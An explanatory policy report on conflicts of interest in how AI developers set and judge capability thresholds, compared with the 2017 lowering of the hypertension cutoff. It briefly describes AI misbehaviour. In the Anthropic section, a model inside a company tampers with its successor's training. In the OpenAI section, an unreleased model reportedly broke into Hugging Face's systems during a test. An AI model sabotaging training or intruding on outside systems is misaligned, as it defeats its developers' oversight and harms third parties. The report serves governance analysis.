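# Conflicts of interest in setting capability thresholds for frontier AI safety policies

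## What is a threshold, and how can a conflict of interest bend one?

A frontier safety policy sets out how a developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, will test those models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it will add as the abilities appear. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists twelve companies with a published policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

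Most of these policies commit a developer to stronger safeguards if its model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than a hundred experts, calls such promises "if-then commitments". The capability threshold is the "if", a described level of dangerous ability at which the stronger safeguards apply. The worry about conflicts of interest arises because the company that pays for those safeguards mostly writes the threshold and mostly judges whether a model has crossed it.

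Most of the policies include some form of the same threshold. In the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026, it covers AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. For these systems, Anthropic plans to maintain automatic filters against dangerous exchanges, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared this wording with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's and found that all three describe much the same danger.

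### Four decisions in one rule

Setting and applying a threshold takes four decisions: what to measure, where to draw the line, whether a given case has crossed it, and what follows if it has. For high blood pressure, for example, someone chose to measure systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, and set a cutoff, such as 140 millimeters of mercury. A nurse checks which side of the cutoff a patient is on, and a guideline recommends a change of diet or a pill for patients above it.

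AI thresholds would ideally be based on harm, but nobody can measure harm in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the alternatives. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. Estimated risk is the right quantity in principle, but the estimates are too unreliable in practice. Capability is more closely related to danger than compute is and easier to assess reliably than risk, and developers have mostly settled on it.

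A threshold for how much a model helps someone also needs a baseline to measure that help against. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for people with basic training names no baseline. A developer that compared each new model with the best one already on sale would rarely find that the new model added much. Some dangers also have no threshold in some policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for help with cyberattacks, but Anthropic has none.

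Testing can't fully settle where to draw the line, because that is partly a question of values. Somebody has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty. Older industries have set numerical risk thresholds, which state a level of expected harm that somebody has judged unacceptable. In US aviation, Koessler and colleagues report, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. Frontier safety policies typically don't contain a numerical risk threshold.

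If they did, one could work backward from it to a capability threshold. Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm from one kind of attack as

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from a success. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are two attempts a year with some weapon and that a success would kill 10,000 people. If society will accept at most ten extra expected deaths a year from AI, then AI may raise the chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points, since 2 × 0.0005 × 10,000 = 10. The capability threshold belongs at whatever level of ability produces that rise. But when Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the method to actual biological risks, they found the evidence too thin to support a figure. So the line rests on words like "significantly", and on whoever interprets them.

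The same vagueness makes it hard to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, a judgment known as the threshold determination. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which tests will decide this. The company wrote that it was hard to be confident either way about whether Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, had crossed the threshold for people with basic training. OpenAI said in 2025 that it lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5 had met OpenAI's equivalent threshold. Both companies treated their models as if they had crossed the thresholds, as a precaution. That is to their credit, but a less cautious company with the same evidence could probably have made the opposite decision without breaking any rule it had published.

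A threshold's effect also depends on what the developer must do once a model crosses it. In METR's survey, nine of the twelve policies give conditions for halting a release and eight give conditions for halting development, so crossing a threshold can mean anything from extra paperwork to a full stop. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve policies against 65 criteria and concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterward whether it kept its word. A developer could lighten its own burden without moving a threshold by requiring less of itself after a model crosses it.

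### How much a small move matters

Suppose that systolic blood pressure in some population follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 125 and a standard deviation of 15. (These figures are made up for illustration, and real blood pressure is not exactly normally distributed.) About 16% of people are above a cutoff of 140, which is one standard deviation above the mean. About 37% are above a cutoff of 130, which is a third of a standard deviation above the mean. Lowering the cutoff from 140 to 130 would more than double the number of patients without any change in people's health. In a country with 100 million adults, it would add about 21 million patients.

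The effect of moving the cutoff depends heavily on where it starts. Going from 160 to 150 is also a ten-point move, but it adds only about four people in every hundred, because few people have readings that high. Lowering the cutoff by a single point from 140 to 139, where readings are more common, increases the number of patients by about a tenth. A bias too small for anyone involved to notice can therefore be worth a great deal of money to the pills' seller.

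AI capability comes in degrees too. In one test, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. A threshold of one success in ten would cover both models, while a threshold of five would cover only Mythos Preview. Because there are so few frontier models, this choice can determine the safeguards on a product that millions of people use.

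### What counts as a conflict of interest

The US Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the National Academies, defined "conflict of interest" in 2009. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* apply the term to any circumstances in which a secondary interest might unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one. A doctor's primary interest is the patient's welfare, while for someone setting an AI threshold it would be public safety. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favors to friends. Most are respectable, but they become a problem when they weigh more than the primary interest in a decision.

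A conflict of interest is a circumstance, and it exists whether or not it influences anyone's decision. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict of interest in that company's lawsuit, even if she would have ruled against the company. So saying that an expert has a conflict is not an accusation of bias or bad faith, although experts often hear it that way. A conflict also doesn't show that a decision was wrong. A panel full of drug-company consultants may lower a cutoff because a good trial supports doing so.

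The National Academies judge conflicts of interest by a decision-maker's circumstances, rather than by motives or the soundness of the decision, for practical reasons. Outsiders can seldom establish a motive, and research suggests that even small gifts may sway people without their knowing it. The people affected by a decision often can't judge its merits, and those who can may only be able to do so after the damage has happened. Many decisions are also close calls, with plausible reasons on each side, and then much depends on whether the decision-maker can be trusted.

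The severity of a conflict depends on how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could cause. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer and closer, and the decision maker has more discretion. The potential harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. Thresholds leave decision makers a lot of discretion. A word like "significantly" leaves far more than a number does, but even a number leaves some because somebody has to choose the test that produces it.

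The familiar conflicts of interest are financial, such as consulting fees, shares and research grants. A person has an intellectual conflict when their own research, reputation or earlier public position gives them a stake in a conclusion. A cardiologist who has argued for twenty years that doctors should treat mild hypertension has one, and so does an AI researcher who has publicly predicted that some dangerous ability will arrive this year, or that it never will. Conflict-of-interest rules still concentrate on money. The National Academies' reason is that money is easier to count, and therefore to regulate fairly, rather than that it corrupts more than ambition does. There is also a case for applying the term "conflict" to intellectual stakes sparingly, because every expert worth consulting has opinions, and if each opinion counted as a conflict, the term would no longer distinguish some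 experts from others.

An institutional conflict belongs to an organization. The National Academies' introduction to their 2009 work named institutional financial interests, alongside individual ones, as a risk to professional judgment in activities that include writing medical guidelines. A medical society that depends on sponsorship from drug companies has such a conflict even if nobody on its panel has taken a fee. An AI developer can have all of these kinds of conflict at once. The company sells the model, the employee who judges it may own shares in the company, and the colleague who designed the test would like the test to have been a good one.

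A conflict of interest can bend a threshold without anyone cheating. People reason toward answers that suit them, and vague wording makes this easier. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk threshold in advance may prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. They also note that a fixed limit creates an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. The pressure then shifts from setting the threshold to judging whether it has been crossed.

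Some arguments for a laxer threshold have nothing to do with a secondary interest. Filters against weapons questions can obstruct legitimate biologists, whose work also benefits the public. In that case, safety and scientific benefit are arguably both primary interests, and the National Academies would call the clash a conflict of obligation rather than a conflict of interest. Outsiders have difficulty telling the two apart because the same threshold often serves both a developer's revenue and its users' convenience, so the respectable argument and the self-interested one can be worded identically.

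### Why compare AI with medicine?

Blood pressure, blood sugar and cholesterol vary continuously from person to person, with no obvious gap between the well and the sick. Someone has to choose the disease cutoff, the value above which a person is said to have the condition. This is usually done by a guideline panel, a group of experts that writes recommendations for diagnosis and treatment. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) studied these panels because many of their members have financial ties to companies that sell drugs for the condition under discussion.

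A lower cutoff means more patients and usually more sales. It may also be good medicine, if treatment can prevent harm to people just under the old cutoff. Otherwise the result is overdiagnosis, meaning a diagnosis that is correct by the definition but brings the person no net benefit. It can be hard to tell which has happened from the panel's published reasoning alone. But millions of people fall between an old cutoff and a new one, and researchers can follow them for years to find out whether the diagnosis helped them.

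## Who sets AI capability thresholds today, and who decides that one has been crossed?

Any developer can set a capability threshold, or decide that its model is still below one, without an outsider's agreement. The companies differ in which insiders decide and who can overrule them. New laws in California, New York and the European Union add penalties, but mostly for breaking rules that the developers wrote.

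### Anthropic

Anthropic's policy, now at version 3.4, has four thresholds. The first covers AI that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second, a higher one, covers AI that helps a skilled team develop new ones. The third covers systems that people rely on so heavily, and that have so much access, that they could plausibly commit sabotage that later leads to catastrophe. For example, a model inside an AI company might tamper with the training of its successor. The fourth, the automated-research threshold, covers AI that replaces Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speeds up AI progress.

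Some thresholds are worded quite precisely. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons describes a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have had to recruit. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Nobody can run that comparison as an experiment, so deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold is still a matter of judgment.

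At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the company's safety policy, decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and the company usually asks some trusted outsiders for comments. The two officers then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. They tell the board afterward.

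They also tell the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trustees have the least to gain from a lax threshold of anyone in this structure, but their formal powers over thresholds are limited. When the two officers propose a change to the policy, the board approves it "in consultation with" the trust, so the trust can object to the change but not block it. The trust can also demand that outsiders review a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

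The trust does get a veto in one situation. Anthropic may want to go ahead with a risky model by arguing that it adds little danger because rivals' models pose much the same risk. If this comparison plays "a major role" in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. The extra check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure can nearly always point to a rival. But Anthropic does not say who decides how large a role the comparison played. Questions of interpretation generally go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is already one of the two people deciding whether to go ahead with the model.

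The rule on compulsory external review has a similar weakness. Anthropic must commission a review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and if it decides that the model hasn't, the rule doesn't require it to let outsiders check its reasoning.

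Anthropic's employees are better placed than the public to object. At least 200 of them see the complete report, and the company promises to protect anyone who reports a breach of the policy. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

### What version 3.0 changed

Crossing a threshold used to commit Anthropic to more than it does now. In May 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026. Each threshold now comes with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

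Anthropic's plans for itself can fall well short of what it recommends for the industry. If a model could help a skilled team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on detecting the threat. It recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to misuse or steal such a model, which would probably require security designed to stop theft by states. Anthropic aspires to this standard but no longer promises to meet it alone.

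The company's main reason is a collective action problem. If it paused and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The argument is serious, and also convenient for a company that would rather not pause.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund of the research organization GovAI, finds that Anthropic's promise had an escape clause from the start. The original clause applied only in an "extreme emergency". The second version of the policy widened it, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. Before the latest rewrite, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were lax. In practice, it now starts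 from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Another reason for the rewrite was that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, since doing so could have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. Version 3.0 weakens that incentive by letting the company acknowledge a danger and carry on. This probably makes threshold determinations more honest, but it also gives the company more discretion over how to respond.

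Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. The first is when it has or is about to have a model beyond the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is under control, in which case Anthropic must match them. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't quite commit to doing so.

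Williams and Freund initially disliked the rewrite but changed their minds. They would rather a company be honest about its limits than make a promise it wouldn't keep, and they note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. They also think Anthropic could have offered more without giving up much, for example by requiring board approval to release models above a certain capability level. They write that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" without wider outside review.

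### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three kinds of ability: cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, and help with biological and chemical weapons. Each has a High level and a Critical level. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI promises not to release one without sufficient safeguards. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model is High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them.

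At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group does most of the judging. It approves the analyses of possible harm from which OpenAI derives its thresholds. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests on it and chooses in advance what score on each would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. The group reviews the results and can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. The scores alone don't determine the outcome, because the determination also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

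The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions and can do so without the group, which OpenAI specifies cannot "filibuster". The same person appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, as the National Academies define the term, because a member who repeatedly finds that models have crossed thresholds depends for reappointment on the executive whose launches those findings delay.

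The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the chief executive's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic's policy has no such explicit provision for an ordinary Risk Report, although any board can overrule its chief executive. Anthropic has the stricter procedure for responding to rivals. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, and only the usual decision makers have to agree. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the other developer.

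In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting this framework because parts of it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. OpenAI also suspected that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company confirmed this on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, making Astra the first model it had placed at that level.

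The 2025 framework contained no safeguards for a Critical model. It required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified some, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached it and, at the same time, which safeguards it thought necessary. The same company had therefore defined the level, found that its own model had reached it, and specified what would allow the work to continue. The finding also went against OpenAI's commercial interest. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training aimed at release that summer and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing required.

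OpenAI described its current practice on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now moves through three stages: research, use by staff, and public release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a safety review of both the model and its safeguards must come before each move. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. This adds safety checks earlier in a model's life, when a Critical model could already do damage, but the people responsible for them still work for OpenAI or sit on its board.

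OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of frontier training, and it was working on a framework to codify this. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

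### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. The lowest level for weapons, in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* from 2025, covers a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This is closer to a risk threshold than Anthropic's or OpenAI's wording because it refers to expected harm, but it gives no figure. Google also keeps the decisions in the company. An earlier version of the framework named internal committees, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, to approve the response when a model nears a level.

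The table compares these policies with those of six other developers. The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI come from their own documents, and the rest from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which describes the policies as they stood in December 2025.

| Developer | Dangers with thresholds | How the policy draws the line | When the developer promises to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
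| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Descriptions of ability or use | Firm promise only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Two levels, High and Critical | Release at High and development at Critical, until safeguards suffice |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Minimum abilities needed for severe harm | Conditions for release and development |
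| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a listed scenario | Conditions for release and development |
| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | Four grades, from low to critical | Conditions for release and development |
| Amazon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Abilities that could cause severe public safety risks | Conditions for release only |
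| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Mostly scores on tests | Conditions for release only |
| G42 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | Descriptions of ability | Conditions for release and development |
| Magic | Cyberattacks, AI research, self-replication, possibly biological weapons | Illustrative levels, with detailed tests to follow | Conditions for development only |

Because Meta's threshold definition includes the word "uniquely", a model arguably doesn't cross the threshold, however dangerous it is, if criminals could get the same help from a competitor's model. Anthropic sends arguments of this kind to its board and trust when they weigh heavily in a decision, whereas Meta's needs no special approval because it is part of the threshold's definition.

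xAI relies on numbers more than most, but it picks the tests and the passing scores itself, and it describes its thresholds and metrics as ones that it "may utilize". Microsoft prefers descriptions to numbers and defends them as more flexible while the science is young. That is a fair scientific reason, though it also leaves the company more discretion.

The three remaining companies in METR's survey, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, have published policies without capability thresholds of this kind.

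### What the law requires

Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate. Legislators have taken a more modest approach and, as Williams and Freund note, used the companies' own policies as a foundation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves the developer to decide how capable a model must be before it threatens a catastrophe. The developer must publish its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer". The law itself sets thresholds only for who must comply and what counts as a catastrophe. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophe, broadly, as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage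 from a single incident.

A large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. This requirement makes it riskier to ignore a threshold but does little to stop a developer from changing one, because the law allows changes as long as the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A company's most demanding promises may not be the ones it has a legal duty to keep. OpenAI wrote a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework includes a rule about halting development at the Critical level, which has no direct equivalent in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. The voluntary policies aren't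 entirely outside the law, because California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

The legal document also shows how loosely a capability threshold can be tied to harm. OpenAI's own policy targets severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For regulators, it uses California's much lower figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. Yet the second and third tiers for biological weapons in the legal document repeat the High and Critical levels almost word for word. This may be reasonable, since the knowledge needed to kill 50 people with a pathogen might be much the same as that needed to kill thousands. But if OpenAI had worked backward from an acceptable level of harm, one would expect such a large change in the definition of harm to affect the threshold, or at least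 to need some explanation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach and takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill that the legislature first passed also banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have given courts a standard to apply, but not a capability threshold. Amendments agreed with the governor removed it.

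The European Union requires more of developers and has more power to enforce its rules. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risk, and they can show that they do so by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the code, a developer defines its own tiers of risk in terms of capability. The tiers must be measurable, and the developer must include at least one that its model hasn't reached. This last requirement prevents a developer from running out of tiers to cross, but the developer still decides how far away the next one is.

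The requirement that tiers be measurable has already proved hard to meet. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it. It also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Some developers have not signed the full code. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on tiers.

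Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or recall it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither American law gives a state agency comparable powers, so the Commission is the public body best placed to contradict a developer that says its model is safe. But the Commission has no capability thresholds of its own. It would have to argue either that the developer misapplied its own tiers or that the tiers were inadequate, and the law contains no figure that would support the second argument.

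## What happened when the cutoff for hypertension was lowered?

Unlike the European Commission, which has no figure to hold an AI developer to, doctors have had a numerical cutoff for hypertension for decades, along with large trials to test it against. They still disagreed when a panel lowered it. In November 2017, the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and nine other societies lowered the cutoff from 140/90 millimeters of mercury to 130/80. The second number is the diastolic pressure, the low point between heartbeats, and a person has hypertension if either number reaches its cutoff. The panel told doctors to aim for less than 130/80 in patients on treatment.

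Nobody on the panel had ties to companies that sell blood pressure drugs, so drug money doesn't obviously explain the change. But the panel's chair had also led the trial that provided the most support for the lower cutoff.

### The trial behind the new number

Earlier randomized trials had shown that lowering systolic pressure below 150 was worthwhile, but evidence for going lower was limited. The US National Institutes of Health funded the Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial (SPRINT) to test whether a much lower target would help. *A Randomized Trial of Intensive versus Standard Blood-Pressure Control* (Wright, Williamson and colleagues, 2015) reported the results for 9,361 people at 102 American clinics. Participants were at least 50 years old, had a systolic pressure between 130 and 180, and were at increased risk of cardiovascular disease because of existing heart or kidney disease,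 a high risk score, or an age of 75 or more. The investigators excluded people with diabetes or a previous stroke.

The investigators randomly assigned half the participants to a systolic blood pressure target below 120 and half to a target below 140, and doctors adjusted each patient's drugs to reach the target. During the trial, the first group had an average systolic pressure of 121.5 and took an average of 2.8 blood pressure drugs, compared with 134.6 and 1.8 in the second group. They had planned to follow people for about five years, but the sponsor ended the treatment phase after a median of 3.3 years because the group with the lower target was doing clearly better.

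| Outcome | Target below 120 | Target below 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or similar emergency, stroke, heart failure or cardiovascular death | 1.65% a year | 2.19% a year |
| Death from any cause | 1.03% a year | 1.40% a year |
| Any serious adverse event | 38.3% of patients | 37.1% of patients |
| Dangerously low blood pressure | 2.4% of patients | 1.4% of patients |
| Fainting | 2.3% of patients | 1.7% of patients |
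| Acute kidney injury or failure | 4.1% of patients | 2.5% of patients |

Doctors had to treat 61 people to the lower target for a little over three years to prevent one cardiovascular event, and 90 to prevent one death. The trial's safety officer judged that treatment had possibly or definitely caused a serious adverse event in 4.7% of the lower-target group and 2.5% of the comparison group, or about one extra case for every 46 people treated to the lower target. For patients like these, the benefits seem to outweigh the harms.

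The result held when the investigators added events that they had not yet confirmed in 2015. The *Final Report of a Trial of Intensive versus Standard Blood-Pressure Control* (2021) gives rates for the main outcome of 1.77% a year with intensive treatment and 2.40% with standard treatment, and deaths were still about a quarter lower in the intensive group. The difference in heart failure, one of the largest in the original results, disappeared when the investigators included the months after the trial ended.

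The fiercest technical argument was over whether staff had been in the room when SPRINT measured blood pressure. Many people's blood pressure rises when a doctor or nurse is watching. SPRINT's clinics used an automatic device that could wait five minutes and take three readings with the patient alone, which earlier trials had not done. Kjeldsen, Grassi and colleagues (2020), in *Attended vs. Unattended Blood Pressure*, argued that this made SPRINT's readings lower. Using data from participants who had worn monitors for 24 hours, they calculated that an ordinary clinic would have recorded about 132 in one group and 144 in the other. They worried that doctors who copied SPRINT's targets would push patients' pressure too low, causing them to feel ill and give up treatment.

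SPRINT's investigators replied with a survey of their clinics. About 4,100 participants had attended clinics that left patients alone throughout blood pressure checks, and about 2,200 had attended clinics where staff stayed in the room. The lower target reduced cardiovascular events by 38% where patients were alone and by 36% where staff stayed. Kjeldsen and colleagues doubted that staff would remember years later whether they had stayed, but the investigators ran the survey right after the closing visits. The survey is decent evidence that the benefit didn't depend on leaving patients alone, but it doesn't show that SPRINT's readings match those an ordinary doctor takes.

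*Concordance Between Blood Pressure in the Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial* (2020) compares the trial's readings for 3,074 participants with readings from the same people's ordinary medical appointments. The ordinary readings were 7.3 points higher on average in the group with the lower target and 4.6 points higher in the other. Adding those differences to the trial's averages gives roughly 129 and 139, very close to the new cutoff and the old one. This gap is a good reason not to aim for 120 in an ordinary clinic, but it only slightly weakens the case for 130. It is a bigger problem for individual patients, because a person's ordinary reading could be anywhere from about 30 points below the trial reading to 45 above it, and the panel had lowered the cutoff by only ten points.

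### Who gained a diagnosis

SPRINT tested how intensively to treat high blood pressure, and more than 90% of its participants were already taking blood pressure drugs when they joined. The participants' average ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was about 20%. The trial provides no direct evidence about a healthy 45-year-old with a systolic reading of 132, who was newly classified as having hypertension when the cutoff was lowered in late 2017.

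Muntner, Carey and colleagues (2017), in *Potential U.S. Population Impact of the 2017 ... High Blood Pressure Guideline*, applied the old and new definitions of hypertension to a national health survey of 9,623 adults. All seven authors had sat on the guideline panel. The share of adults with hypertension rose from 31.9% under the previous American definition to 45.6% under the new one, or about 103 million people, an increase of roughly 31 million.

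The share of adults for whom the rules recommended drugs rose much less, from 34.3% to 36.2%. (Under the old rules, this share was larger than the share with hypertension because the rules already recommended drugs for some people below 140/90 who had diabetes or kidney disease.) Most of the newly labeled people, about 21 million or 9.4% of all adults, had a low enough risk that the panel recommended only changes such as a better diet and more exercise.

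This makes the change look mostly like relabeling, but the two-point rise leaves out patients who were already taking drugs. The panel also lowered the blood pressure target for these patients. Muntner and colleagues found that 39.0% of them were above the old target and 53.4% were above the new one. Bringing the extra patients down to the new target would often take a higher dose or another pill, so the change probably affected drug use more than the two-point figure suggests.

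Canada would have seen a similar jump. *Prevalence of Hypertension, Treatment, and Blood Pressure Targets in Canada*, a study of 594,492 people, estimates that the American definition would raise the share of adults with hypertension from 24.2% to 42.4%. Most of the people affected had a low or moderate risk of cardiovascular disease.

Bell, Doust and Glasziou (2018), in *Incremental benefits and harms of the 2017 ... high blood pressure guideline*, assessed the benefits and harms of the extra diagnoses. They used a checklist for changes to disease definitions, which focuses on people who have the condition only under the new definition. They warned that wider definitions usually label low-risk people as unwell, which can harm them.

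The benefit of treatment depends heavily on a patient's starting risk. Suppose that treatment cuts everyone's risk of a cardiovascular event by a quarter, about as much as in SPRINT. Over ten years, it would prevent five events among 100 people with a ten-year risk of 20%, but only one among 100 people with a risk of 4%. The side effects don't shrink in the same way. In medical records of low-risk patients with mild hypertension, treatment was associated with about three extra cases of fainting per 100 people over ten years, with no sign of a benefit. A heart attack is much worse than a faint, and records can mislead because doctors choose whom to treat. But even if the benefit is real, it outweighs the harm by much less in this group than among SPRINT's participants.

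The assumption of an equal percentage benefit may also be too optimistic. According to *Broadening risk factor or disease definition as a driver for overdiagnosis*, a review of research on wider definitions, trials in people with similar blood pressure but lower risk found no benefit from treatment. The 2017 panel partly accounted for this by not recommending drugs for most low-risk people between the old and new cutoffs, but it still classified them as having hypertension.

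Bress, Colantonio and colleagues (2019) modeled the guideline's effects nationwide in *Potential Cardiovascular Disease Events Prevented with Adoption of the 2017 ... Blood Pressure Guideline*. They estimated that meeting the new targets would prevent more cardiovascular events than meeting either of two older sets of targets, but could also cause nearly 3.3 million more serious adverse events over ten years than leaving blood pressure at current levels. The panel's chair, Paul Whelton, was among the authors, so it is unlikely that he was trying to hide the harms. However, the estimate was published after the panel had made its decision.

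### The family physicians' objection

Judged by financial ties, the usual test, this panel was unusually free of conflicts. Whelton, Carey and colleagues (2017) state in the guideline itself that the two heart organizations paid for the work without commercial support and that the members volunteered their time. None of the 21 members had a relationship with a company in the blood pressure business. The trial was publicly funded, and the two drug companies that donated some of the pills had no other role in it. The commercial stakes were also lower than they might have been, because the panel's evidence reviewers found no class of drug significantly better as a first treatment than thiazides, a family of old and cheap diuretics.

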